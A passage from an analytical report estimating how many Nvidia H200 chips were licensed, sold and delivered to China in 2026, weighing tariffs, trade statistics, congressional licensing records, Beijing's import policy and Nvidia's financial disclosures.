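| 75% | $450 million | 18.75% |
| 50% | $300 million | 12.5% |

Duty receipts can't be converted into a chip count without knowing the declared value. At a declared value of $27,000, each H200 would incur $6,750 in duty, so every $100 million collected would represent about 14,800 chips. At half that value, the same $100 million would represent about 29,600.

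### The trail in trade statistics

A licensed H200 should appear in trade records several times on its way to China.

| Step | Where it should appear | Expected size for $2.4 billion of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival from Taiwan | US imports of computers and computer parts | Up to $2.4 billion |
| Payment of duty | Tariff heading 9903.79.01 | Up to $0.6 billion |
| Departure | US exports of foreign-made goods, to Hong Kong or China | About $2.4 billion |
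| Transit through Hong Kong, if used | Hong Kong's imports, then its re-exports to the mainland | The part sent that way |
| Arrival on the mainland | Chinese imports, probably listed as Taiwanese | Only what clears customs |

In American trade statistics, "re-exports" are foreign-made goods that leave the United States unchanged. In export-control law, a "reexport" is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An H200 that travels from Taiwan through California to Shanghai is therefore a re-export in the trade figures but an ordinary export under its licence.

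Chips arriving in the United States would be the hardest to pick out, because the H200 shares its customs categories with other computer equipment and American data centres buy far more of Nvidia's chips than China does. Nvidia's worldwide data-centre revenue in the quarter to July was 37 times its $2.4 billion of sales to China in the following quarter. Departures should be easier to notice, because Nvidia has little other reason to send data-centre chips from the United States to China. Monthly export figures could also show when in the quarter the chips left.

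The tariff heading provides the most specific trace, because Washington created it for chips of this kind. But the duty collected under it would give only an upper limit on the duty from Nvidia's China sales. AMD's chips use the same heading, and H200s for a smaller American data centre could too, since the data-centre exemption requires more than 100 megawatts of new demand for AI. Nvidia would also owe duty on chips that it imported for China but did not ship there.

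Shipments through Hong Kong further complicate tracking because US export rules have treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, but American, Hong Kong and Chinese trade statistics all list it separately. Chips in a Hong Kong warehouse would appear in American exports and Hong Kong imports but not in mainland imports. Once they reached the mainland, Chinese customs would normally list them by country of origin, so they would be counted with the much larger flow of chips from Taiwan.

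### What Congress could see

Licence applications are confidential, including the buyers and quantities, but some members of Congress can get this information. The Commerce Department must give licensing information to the chair or senior minority member of a relevant committee on request, according to the Office of Congressman Gregory W. Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power*. Meeks, a Democrat, used this power with Senator Elizabeth Warren to demand information about the planned sales.

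For most of 2026, the public learned about the H200 licences from hearings and unnamed sources. In February, David Peters, who leads export enforcement at the Commerce Department, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). In May, Reuters reported that the department had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy the chip.

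Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the same committee on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" and described the number shipped as "very few", according to Reuters reporters Shepardson and Freifeld. Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, reported that this covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland, so it is also evidence against a large stock waiting in Hong Kong at that point. "Very few" is not a number, although BIS could have calculated one from export declarations.

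The first official figures for approvals came on 19 November 2026, two days after Nvidia said it had stopped shipping. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used the Export Control Reform Act to publish licensing records. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000.

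*House panel releases records* (2026), from the automated local news site J News Network, reports figures from a BIS summary dated 11 May 2026, covering applications since December for the H200 and the MI325X. BIS had approved 879,868 of the 3,444,160 chips requested, under 21 applications. The records list the approved licences as "Approved, not shipped".

| Buyer | Chips approved |
|---|---|
| Tencent and subsidiaries | 150,000 |
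| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |
| All other buyers | 607,868 |
| Total | 879,868 |

The four named companies account for less than a third of the total. The committee named them because they are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Being on that list does not automatically disqualify them, since the H200 rule relies on BIS's own lists and definitions of military users. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) gives the same numbers for these buyers.

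The requests were much larger. J News Network reports that Nvidia applied on 19 December 2025, before the rule existed, to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone. The Chinese business outlet Caixin, in *美国接受中企340万颗芯片出口申请 仅批87.9万大量未出货* (2026), puts the applications for Alibaba and its subsidiaries at 948,950. The requests are an unreliable measure of demand because an application doesn't commit anyone to buy, and two applications may cover the same planned purchase through different middlemen. About 26% of the requested chips were approved (879,868 of 3,444,160), but this isn't a true approval rate if some applications were still waiting for a decision in May.

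The total includes AMD's MI325X chips, so it is an upper limit for the H200 at that date. It equals at least 880,000 H100-equivalents, since the H200 counts as 1 and the MI325X as about 1.3. If BIS counted approved chips against the 50% cap, Nvidia and AMD must together have shipped at least about 1.76 million of these two models to American users. Approving every request would have required shipments of 6.9 million.

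The release is hard to reconcile with the "small amounts" of H200s that Nvidia had told investors its licences covered. If most of the 879,868 chips were H200s, they would have been worth up to $23.8 billion at $27,000 each. AMD chips may account for a large share, or BIS may have recorded approvals whose conditions Nvidia had not accepted, as happened with ByteDance. In November Nvidia again spoke of "strict conditions and limited volumes", which gives little indication of how many chips its licences cover.

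The approved volume after 11 May is still unknown, but it probably grew. Shepardson and Freifeld reported that by July BIS had also cleared a unit of the telecoms company ZTE and two other Chinese firms to buy advanced Nvidia or AMD chips. In November, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people who said that Kessler had pressed staff in recent months to approve H200 sales faster. Two of them said that he had sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*).

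These accounts rest on unnamed sources, and the Commerce Department says its rule imposes significant extra security requirements. If the accounts are right, an approval is weaker evidence that officials thoroughly checked Nvidia's nine certifications. BIS was also short of experience, with turnover of nearly 20% among its rulemaking and licensing staff over a year, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

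Bloomberg's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) reports that Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act on the same day that Nvidia filed its application for Tencent. The bill would require the government to notify Congress of chip sales to adversaries if the chips are at least as capable as the H20.

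## Why did Beijing hold back H200s that Washington had approved?

A US licence lets Nvidia sell H200s to a Chinese company, but Chinese authorities decide whether the chips can enter the mainland. They have never published an import quota for the H200 or a list of approved buyers. Most of what outsiders know about their decisions comes from a few news organisations quoting unnamed people. American officials and Nvidia have occasionally commented on the record.

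### From a pause to the first deliveries

In early January 2026, a week before the US licensing rule came out, The Information reported that Beijing had told technology companies to pause H200 orders. According to Invezz's *Nvidia’s China tightrope* (2026), Beijing wanted to prevent companies from stockpiling American chips while it was still settling the import conditions. Liu Pengyu, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said that China would base its development "on its own strengths" and was willing to keep talking.

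Later reports that month are hard to reconcile. On 8 January, Bloomberg reported that Beijing would probably approve imports for commercial use within the quarter, but not for the military, government agencies, critical infrastructure or state-owned companies. On 13 January, the day BIS released its rule, The Information reported that officials would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research labs. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026), which covers both reports, adds that companies were to buy the chips only when "necessary". Officials did not define the word, which left them room to loosen the policy later.

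Reuters then reported that Chinese customs had told agents that H200s could not enter the country, which All About Industries' *H200 in China* calls a de facto import ban. Two weeks later, on 28 January, Reuters reported that Beijing had approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to *China approves import of high-end Nvidia AI chips* (Edwards, 2026). The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* reports that the approval was conditional.

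Nvidia delivered no H200s to China that winter. It had told Chinese clients it hoped to ship 40,000 to 80,000 of them before the Lunar New Year in mid-February, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February*, but the plan depended on Beijing's approval. In May, Kress said Nvidia still had no H200 revenue from China and did not know whether Beijing would allow any of the chips in, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).

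The policy loosened in July. The Information, citing two people, reported on 8 July that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s. Each company had to state how many it needed and why, and the total might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) puts that total at less than half of what Chinese companies had requested. A total of 200,000 would be a tenth of the roughly two million chips that Chinese customers had reportedly ordered by January.

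The first sizeable deliveries came to light on 18 August, when the Financial Times, also citing two people, reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in the preceding weeks (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). Tom's Hardware reported that every purchase needed individual approval from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency (*First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*). Reuters' sources said Beijing had still not approved imports in large volumes by 6 November (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026).

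### Nvidia for training, Chinese chips for answering users

According to 권 (2026), in *中, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진*, the July report also included a condition that companies use H200s only for training models and use Chinese chips for inference (running a finished model to answer users). AsiaOne gives a milder version of the same report, in which Beijing wanted companies to "prioritise" Chinese processors for inference, which would leave them some choice about using H200s for that work.

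The division reflects a difference between training and inference. To train a large model, thousands of chips work on one task for weeks and constantly exchange results, so a slow connection or an unreliable chip can hold up all the others. For inference, an operator can divide users' requests among many small groups of chips, so weaker chips can do the work, though it is more expensive. The Decoder reports that Huawei and other Chinese companies can make chips for inference but lack the technology to train large models. TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026) attributes Nvidia's lead in training to its mature software and the fast connections between its chips.

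If the July report is right, Beijing was allowing in American chips for work that Chinese chips did badly and reserving the rest of the market for domestic manufacturers. That remaining market is large because demand for inference grows with every new user. The policy also fits with what happened in 2025, when officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, a chip best suited to inference.

A training-only rule would be convenient for anyone converting chips into computing power. The H200's extra memory helps less with training, so its rating of one H100-equivalent would be more accurate.

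Such a rule would be hard to enforce because a company can switch an H200 from training to inference without moving it. Training and inference also overlap. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well, so much of the computing is inference.

### Sending the rest to Hong Kong

The Financial Times reported in August that Washington had cleared companies to buy up to 100,000 H200s each, but Beijing wanted them to keep most of these chips off the mainland. Regulators told companies they could ship the chips to Hong Kong and use them there, according to The Standard.

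The Next Web questions the figure of 100,000, because Bloomberg reported in March that the limit was 75,000 per company and no source has documented an increase. The licensing records that Congress published in November fit the lower number better. By 11 May, BIS had approved 75,000 chips for Alibaba and 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries. BIS could have raised the limit after that date.

A company can take delivery in Hong Kong without a mainland import approval. Its engineers in Beijing or Shenzhen can then use the chips over a network. The US rule requires a description of security at the site where the chips will run, so a company with a licence for a mainland data centre might need BIS permission to use Hong Kong instead.

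The chips also need electricity and data centre space. Hong Kong had 47 data centres in April 2026, with room for 581 megawatts of computing equipment, and companies were planning or building another 671 megawatts, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Hong Kong's data centre boom* (2026). A server with eight H200s draws up to 10,200 watts, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*. That is up to 1,275 watts per chip, including its share of the rest of the server but not building cooling.

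| H200s in Hong Kong | Maximum server power | Compared with the existing 581 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 2% |
| 75,000 | 96 MW | 16% |
| 100,000 | 128 MW | 22% |
| 1,000,000 (ten companies with 100,000 each) | 1,275 MW | 219% |

One company's full allowance would take up more than a fifth of Hong Kong's existing capacity, much of which other customers presumably occupy. Ten such allowances would exceed the city's 1,252 megawatts of existing and planned capacity combined. The Tom's Hardware headline claim that Hong Kong "can't power them" is correct for all the chips Washington licensed, but too strong for a first batch of a few tens of thousands.

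Hong Kong seems to be shorter of suitable buildings than of electricity. The power company CLP sold 17,038 gigawatt-hours there in the first half of 2026, and data centres used 7.1% of it, according to The Standard's *CLP first half net profit climbs to nearly HK6b*. Those sales average about 3,900 megawatts, so 100,000 H200s running at full power would add roughly 3%, not counting cooling. CLP Power (2026) said its supply planning already covered a new data-centre cluster at Sandy Ridge, and RTHK's *CLP profit rises 6.6pc to HK$6b in first half* (2026) reports that CLP planned substations for 18 data centres in the north of the territory. Eight of these facilities were ready for use.

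That does not help a company that needs a large, fully equipped data centre at once. According to Engadget's *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*, ByteDance and Tencent had no data centres in Hong Kong. Tencent's cloud business has long offered customers servers there, so the report may mean only that Tencent owned no suitable building. According to TechRepublic, a person familiar with the matter called the situation "a dilemma" and hoped that Beijing would gradually relax its control.

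A stock of H200s in Hong Kong would not prove that Beijing had given the instruction. More than half of China's chip imports already pass through the city, worth about $124 billion between January and May, according to The Next Web. Chips waiting there for import approval would look the same as chips a company had agreed to keep there.

### Protection, suspicion or bargaining

US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in May that China's government was not letting companies buy the H200 because it wanted to keep their investment "focused on their own domestic industry". The Financial Times' sources gave the same reason in August. This account suited Lutnick because it blamed Beijing, rather than his own department's conditions, for the missing sales. But it fits much of what was reported. A government trying to build demand for domestic chips would make companies justify each foreign purchase,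 and would allow the purchase where the domestic alternative was inadequate. In July Beijing reportedly did both, and companies had to explain why a Chinese chip would not do, according to Feng (2026) in *Game-changer?*. In January officials had also considered requiring every H200 buyer to purchase a set proportion of Chinese chips.

Chinese chipmakers were growing. Moore Threads increased its revenue by 147% in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026). Caixin's *U.S. Eases Restrictions on Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China* (2026) reports that Cambricon's half-year revenue grew 43-fold to $413 million. These figures are weak evidence of Beijing's motives, because Chinese chipmakers would have gained from a shortage of Nvidia chips whatever had caused it. The companies also started from a low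 base. Even after its growth, Cambricon's half-year revenue was less than a tenth of what Nvidia earned from the H20 in its last quarter before the 2025 ban.

Two reports fit this explanation badly. An H200 running in Hong Kong can replace a Chinese chip as well as one running in Shanghai, so the Hong Kong instruction protects domestic chipmakers only as long as companies struggle to use the chips there. And in October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million units of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card, worth over $35 billion at list prices. If Beijing lets those orders through, it is not strictly reserving inference for Chinese chips.

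Another explanation is that Beijing did not trust the supplier to keep delivering or to deliver safe chips. Reuters emphasises China's concern about depending on American technology. That concern is easy to understand after Washington cut off the H20 within days in 2025. By Huang's account, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to zero. A government worried about another cut-off would let companies use H200s as a stopgap but limit the total. The reported ceiling of 200,000 fits that explanation, as does the view of analysts who told Feng that Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" while domestic chipmakers caught up.

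Fear of tampering would lead to different restrictions. Beijing has cited cybersecurity. A government that suspected hidden functions in the chips would care most about who used them and where. The reported January ban on military, government and state-owned users fits that concern, and keeping chips in Hong Kong would at least put them outside mainland data centres. The US requirement that an American laboratory inspect each shipment is unlikely to have reassured Chinese officials. But the risk of a back door would not depend on whether a suitable Chinese chip existed, and it would not obviously be smaller in training than in inference.

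The third possibility is that Beijing was refusing H200s in order to get better chips. If so, we would expect it to have loosened its policy after an American concession on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But Washington was still barring Blackwell when Beijing eased restrictions on purchases in July, and The Information's sources attributed the easing to soaring demand for computing power. In *What China's rumored limited reopening to Nvidia's H200 implies*, Hsiao (2026) connects the policy with the balance between American export leverage and Chinese self-reliance, but does not report an offer.

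Holding out would also have deprived China of computing power. Three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Stressing China's gain helps the article's case against selling the chips, but even a much smaller gain would be a lot to give up for a concession that might never come.

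Protecting domestic chipmakers and limiting dependence explain most of the reported policy, though the two motives are hard to separate in practice. The NDRC's reported role supports this explanation, since it is an economic planning agency. The internet regulator had led the public questioning of Nvidia over the H20. Suspicion of the hardware probably influenced which users and locations Beijing would accept. Bargaining is the least supported explanation, although negotiators would have had good reason to keep it private.

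Beijing was only one obstacle. In February Nvidia had not yet accepted the American customer-screening terms for ByteDance. When it stopped shipping in November, Kress gave no reason. Harvey Jones, the company's new chair, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) describes the management that took over after Huang's resignation that month as clearly more cautious about China. The board had just set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls. The $2.4 billion of licensed sales was about 2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter, so the company could afford to give them up.

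### Checking the reports against Nvidia's sales

Some of these reports can be checked against Nvidia's sales figures. The table converts chips into dollars at $27,000 each. Nvidia's licensed sales came to less than $0.89 billion in the quarter to July and $2.4 billion in the quarter to October, or less than $3.3 billion in total.

| Report | What Nvidia disclosed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January: customs turns H200s away | No Hopper data-centre shipments to China in the quarter to April | Consistent |
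| January: Nvidia aims to ship 40,000–80,000 chips by mid-February ($1.1–2.2 billion) | None shipped that quarter | Did not happen |
| January: Beijing approves over 400,000 chips ($10.8 billion) | Less than $3.3 billion of sales by 25 October | No sales on that scale |
| July: total approvals may stay below 200,000 ($5.4 billion) | Less than $3.3 billion of sales by 25 October | Consistent, but no proof of a ceiling |
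| August: ByteDance and Tencent receive 10,000 each ($540 million) | $2.4 billion of sales in the quarter to October | Sales confirmed, buyers and location not |
| July and August: training only, NDRC approval, most chips to Hong Kong | Nothing | Unconfirmed |

The January approval may still have been real, because 400,000 approved chips would have produced no revenue if Beijing attached conditions that the companies or Nvidia could not meet. Nvidia's figures also can't show which government stopped a sale, since they would include no shipments in the quarter to April whether Chinese customs had turned chips away or Nvidia had been unable to accept American terms. Kress's remark in May is better evidence of Beijing's role, because she said specifically that imports were in doubt.

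Repetition makes some of the other claims look better supported than they are. News outlets in several countries reported the 200,000 ceiling, but they all relied on The Information and its two sources. Feng and colleagues at the South China Morning Post had their own source for the limited purchases, but not for the number. The deliveries are better supported, because a Reuters source said in November that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips, which matches what the Financial Times had reported in August. The NDRC and China's industry ministry did not respond to Reuters' questions.

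### Two governments, two vetoes

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced that BIS would review applications case by case, and China's NDRC reportedly reviews purchases the same way. A licensed chip can enter the mainland legally only if both agencies approve it for the same company, so each company can import no more than the smaller of its two allowances. The sum of these smaller allowances can be well below the total either government has approved.

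| Company (invented numbers) | US licence | Chinese approval | Most that can enter the mainland |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| B | 75,000 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 20,000 | 0 |
| Total | 150,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |

DeepSeek may be a real example of Company C. Beijing reportedly told it in July that it could buy H200s, but press reports on the American approvals named Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and JD.com without mentioning DeepSeek. Unless DeepSeek also has an American licence, its Chinese approval does not increase the number of chips that can arrive.

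By 11 May BIS had approved 879,868 chips, including some from AMD. If Beijing's ceiling was below 200,000, fewer than 23% of those chips could have entered the mainland with its permission, even if all of Beijing's approvals matched American ones. The American count is therefore only an upper limit on licensed arrivals, and it does not cover smuggled chips. It is also a poor guide to changes in the trade, because a company can stop shipping while its licences remain valid.

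## How many H200s were sold, and how many reached mainland China?

Nvidia's revenue figures imply that it sold roughly 89,000 to 122,000 H200s to Chinese customers before it stopped shipping. Press reports of deliveries suggest that perhaps 30,000 to 60,000 of them reached the mainland. Both ranges are far below the two million chips that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered. They are also hard to reconcile with a report that 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong.

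The publicly available figures cover different stages of the trade, and about half come from press reports rather than Nvidia or a government.

| Published in 2026 | Figure | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2 million chips, worth $54 billion | Ordered | Press reports |
| February | No H200 revenue so far | Billed | Nvidia |
| May | No Hopper data-centre chips to China in the quarter to 26 April | Shipped | Nvidia |
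| 14 July | "Very few" H200s so far | Exported from the US | Head of BIS |
| August | About 500,000 chips | Held by Nvidia | Press reports |
| 18 August | About 10,000 each for ByteDance and Tencent | Delivered | Financial Times, two unnamed people |
| 26 August | Less than 1% of $89.0 billion in the quarter to 26 July | Billed | Nvidia |
| 6 November | About 10,000 each for several companies | Delivered | AsiaOne, one unnamed person |
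| 6 November | About 600,000 chips | Stored in Hong Kong | AsiaOne, two unnamed people |
| 17 November | $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October | Billed | AsiaOne, quoting Kress |

Nvidia made almost no licensed sales in the first months of 2026. After its quarter to 25 January, it told investors that it had earned about $60 million in total from H20s under the 2025 licences, and that it did not know whether China would let any H200s in. About $50 million of that came in the quarter to October 2025, leaving roughly $10 million for the quarter to January. Nvidia (2026) reported that none of its $75.2 billion in worldwide data-centre revenue in the quarter to April came from Hopper chips shipped to China. The H200 count therefore starts in late April 2026 at the earliest.

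### From $2.4 billion to 89,000 chips

Nvidia gave only an upper limit of $890 million for the quarter to July, which at $27,000 per chip is at most about 33,000 chips. The true number could be much lower, because BIS chief Jeffrey Kessler spoke of "very few" exports when only 12 days of the quarter remained.

The estimate for the quarter to October is firmer. Dividing $2.4 billion in revenue by $27,000 per chip gives about 89,000 chips. Nvidia rounded the revenue, so the true amount could be between $2.35 billion and $2.45 billion. This rounding changes the estimate by less than 2,000 chips either way, much less than uncertainty about the price does.

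| Price per H200 | Quarter to July, at most | Quarter to October | Both quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| $21,600 | 41,000 | 111,000 | 111,000–152,000 |
| $27,000 | 33,000 | 89,000 | 89,000–122,000 |
| $32,400 | 27,500 | 74,000 | 74,000–101,500 |

The $27,000 price is calculated from the reported order book ($54 billion for 2 million chips). Buyers were discussing it in January, and Nvidia has not confirmed it. Prices on the unofficial market give it some support. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, an eight-chip H200 server in mainland China cost more than 6 million yuan by the end of October 2026, about three times the price a year earlier. That puts the earlier price at around 2 million yuan, or about $36,000 per chip at seven yuan to the dollar, including each chip's share of the server's processors, memory and casing. A price of $27,000 for a bare chip is reasonably consistent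 with that, although middlemen's prices are a loose guide to what Nvidia charges large customers.

Some of the $2.4 billion may have come from H20s, because in November Kress spoke of "licensed Hopper data centre products", and the H20 is also a Hopper chip. If a tenth of the revenue had come from H20s at $12,000 each, Nvidia would have sold 80,000 H200s and 20,000 H20s, which is 100,000 chips but only about 83,000 H100-equivalents. Chinese buyers had shown almost no interest in the H20 since the summer of 2025, so the real share was probably much smaller. This uncertainty doesn't apply to the quarter to July, because Kress referred specifically to "Hopper 200 products", according to FactSet's transcript, *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026).

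At $27,000 a chip, Nvidia's licensed sales were 4% to 6% of the reported orders. They were also at most 14% of the 879,868 chips that BIS had approved by 11 May, a total that includes some AMD chips.

### When a chip becomes revenue

Under American accounting rules, the main signs that a customer has control of the goods, and that Nvidia can record the sale, are legal title, physical possession, the risk of loss and an obligation to pay. The contract usually settles when these change hands, and Nvidia's delivery terms with its Chinese buyers are not public. Different terms would put the same chip in different places on the day it became revenue:

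- If the buyer's freight company collects the chips from the American testing laboratory, Nvidia can record the sale before they leave the United States.
- If Nvidia has to deliver to a warehouse in Hong Kong, it records the sale there, whatever Chinese customs officers later decide.
- If Nvidia has to deliver to a data centre in Shanghai, it records nothing until the chips have cleared customs and arrived.

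The rules even allow a seller to record a sale for goods still in its own warehouse, if the buyer asked it to hold them and it can't give them to anyone else. The 89,000 chips of the October quarter could therefore have been on the mainland, in Hong Kong, in transit or still in the United States when Nvidia recorded their sale.

Nvidia's customer advances, which are payments for products it has not yet delivered, do not show whether Chinese buyers prepaid for H200s. The balance rose from $297 million at the end of April to $2.8 billion on 26 July, just before the quarter in which Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips. Some of that $2.8 billion, which would pay for about 104,000 H200s, may have come from Chinese buyers. But Nvidia received $15.6 billion of advances from customers worldwide in the first half of the year and recognised $13.0 billion of advances as revenue in the same period,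 so the increase could also have come from other customers.

### The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

On 6 November Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were stored in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. At $27,000 each they would be worth $16.2 billion, but Nvidia's licensed sales up to 25 October came to less than $3.3 billion. Even if every chip Nvidia had sold was still in Hong Kong, those sales would leave about 478,000 of the stored chips, worth $12.9 billion, unaccounted for. Some of the chips it sold had reportedly reached the mainland, so the gap is closer to 500,000.

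BIS had approved enough chips for a stock of this size, but getting them to Hong Kong in time would have been difficult. Each chip sent there needed a licence and had to pass through an American laboratory. Kessler's "very few" in mid-July also covered Hong Kong, so the whole stock would have had to build up in 115 days, at over 5,000 chips a day. The 25% tariff on it would have been about $4 billion if importers declared the full sale price, or $2 billion if they declared half.

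Nvidia is very unlikely to have sold the missing chips in the 12 days between 25 October, when its figure stops, and the report. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), Nvidia expected revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, in the quarter to 31 January 2027, with no data-centre computing revenue from China. The missing $12.9 billion is about 10% of that forecast and more than three times its margin of error. Nvidia would hardly have left out a sale that large if it had already made it.

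A better explanation is that Nvidia still owned most of the chips, so it would have no revenue from them to report, wherever they were. To check whether its accounts could include that many unsold chips, we need an estimate of what each one costs to make. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so its products cost it about a quarter of their selling price. If that ratio holds for the H200 before the tariff, each chip costs about $6,750.

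| Inventory | January 2026 | 26 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | $3.8 billion | $11.3 billion |
| Part-finished goods | $8.8 billion | $13.4 billion |
| Finished goods | $8.8 billion | $6.9 billion |
| Total | $21.4 billion | $31.6 billion |

The 500,000 H200s that Nvidia reportedly held in August would have cost it about $3.4 billion. That is about half the value of its finished goods in late July, or a smaller share if some of the chips were still part-finished. Nvidia's accounts don't indicate that its stock of unsold H200s was growing. Finished goods fell from $9.2 billion in April to $6.9 billion in July, and the increase in total inventory came from materials and part-finished products as the company prepared to launch its next generation, Vera Rubin. The H200 stock could still have grown if stocks of other chips shrank by more.

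The cost of 600,000 chips would be about $4.1 billion. Companies normally add import duty to the cost of their stock, so the tariff could raise this to $8.1 billion, more than all the finished goods Nvidia held in July.

Nvidia's write-offs are another check. By July Nvidia had taken a $0.4 billion charge on H200s and related supply commitments, enough to cover about 59,000 chips at most. If it held 500,000, it evidently still expected to sell the rest. Writing off $4.1 billion in the October quarter would have cut its gross margin by about 3.5 percentage points, but Nvidia reported a margin of 74.8%, down only 0.2 points. Nvidia forecast a lower margin of 71% to 72% for the following quarter, but Kress had already given that range in August and attributed it to the price of memory chips.

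So Nvidia probably wasn't holding hundreds of thousands of H200s that it considered unsaleable, though it might have held chips that it planned to sell outside China. The H200 works just as well there, and Kress said in August that supply would remain a bottleneck until at least the end of fiscal 2028. This would explain how Nvidia could hold a large stock without a large loss, but not why it had paid billions of dollars in tariffs to move the chips to Hong Kong before Beijing had agreed to let them in.

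**Server makers outside China.** If Taiwanese server makers had bought the H200s for Chinese clients, the revenue would appear under Taiwan, where the total is large enough to hide it. Nvidia's revenue from customers based in Taiwan rose from $12.0 billion in the previous quarter to $27.0 billion in the quarter to July. The $15.0 billion increase alone is almost as much as the Hong Kong stock would be worth.

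The timing doesn't fit, however, because Kessler reported that exports were still minimal after most of that quarter had passed. Over the same two quarters, revenue from customers based in the United States fell from $63.8 billion to $60.1 billion. American cloud companies may simply have bought more of their equipment through Taiwanese manufacturers.

It is also unclear whether the $2.4 billion excludes such sales. On the August call, Kress described the H200 figure as shipments to customers based in China, while Nvidia's filing on the same day described it as shipments to China. Chips sold through a Taiwanese server maker might not count under Kress's description but should count under the filing's. The server maker would still have needed to send its machines through the United States, because BIS applies a presumption of denial to exports from other countries. Such sales could explain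 some of the gap, but probably not half a million chips.

No plausible discount explains the gap between 600,000 chips and Nvidia's total of less than $3.3 billion. Selling that many chips for that total would mean Nvidia had charged under $5,500 each. That is below the estimated cost of making an H200 and less than half the price of an H20, which has about a seventh of the computing speed. Meanwhile, sellers on the unofficial market were asking Chinese buyers for more than $100,000 per chip for H200 servers.

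The 600,000 figure may be wrong. Two unnamed people gave it to Reuters, and Nvidia did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. The sources may have known of a real stock but misjudged its size. They could also have been counting chips that Nvidia had set aside for China, wherever it kept them, or chips that Chinese companies had permission to buy. Bloomberg had reported a US limit of 75,000 chips per company, so eight companies with that allowance could buy exactly 600,000 in total. The match may be a coincidence, but it shows how someone could have mistaken an approved volume for a stock before the figure reached Reuters.

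The most likely explanation seems to be that the figure is overstated, because a real stock of that size would have required a great deal of testing, tariff payments and transport in under four months, for chips that Nvidia had not sold. A smaller stock in Hong Kong is believable, since Beijing had reportedly told companies to keep most of their H200s there and Nvidia's sales could account for tens of thousands of chips. American trade statistics could help settle the question, because $16 billion of foreign-made computer equipment exported to Hong Kong between July and early November would stand out even in figures that don't name the chip.

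### How many chips landed

No customs record gives the number of H200s on the mainland, so any estimate has to combine Nvidia's sales with the reported deliveries. The three estimates below cover only licensed chips up to 25 October and assume that "received" and "obtained" meant physical delivery on the mainland.

| Estimate | Further assumption | Chips landed |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Only the deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent took place, at 10,000 each | 20,000 |
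| Middle | "Several" companies means three to six, at 10,000 each | 30,000–60,000 |
| High | Every chip that Nvidia sold had arrived, at $27,000 each | 89,000–122,000 |

The actual number could be below the low estimate. The Next Web questioned whether the August deliveries went to the mainland, and if they went to Hong Kong, the number of chips that had reached the mainland by then could have been close to zero. Reuters later reported, citing three people, that China had allowed some of the chips in, which makes a near-zero total for the whole period less likely. The high estimate would rise to 152,000 if the average price was 20% lower.

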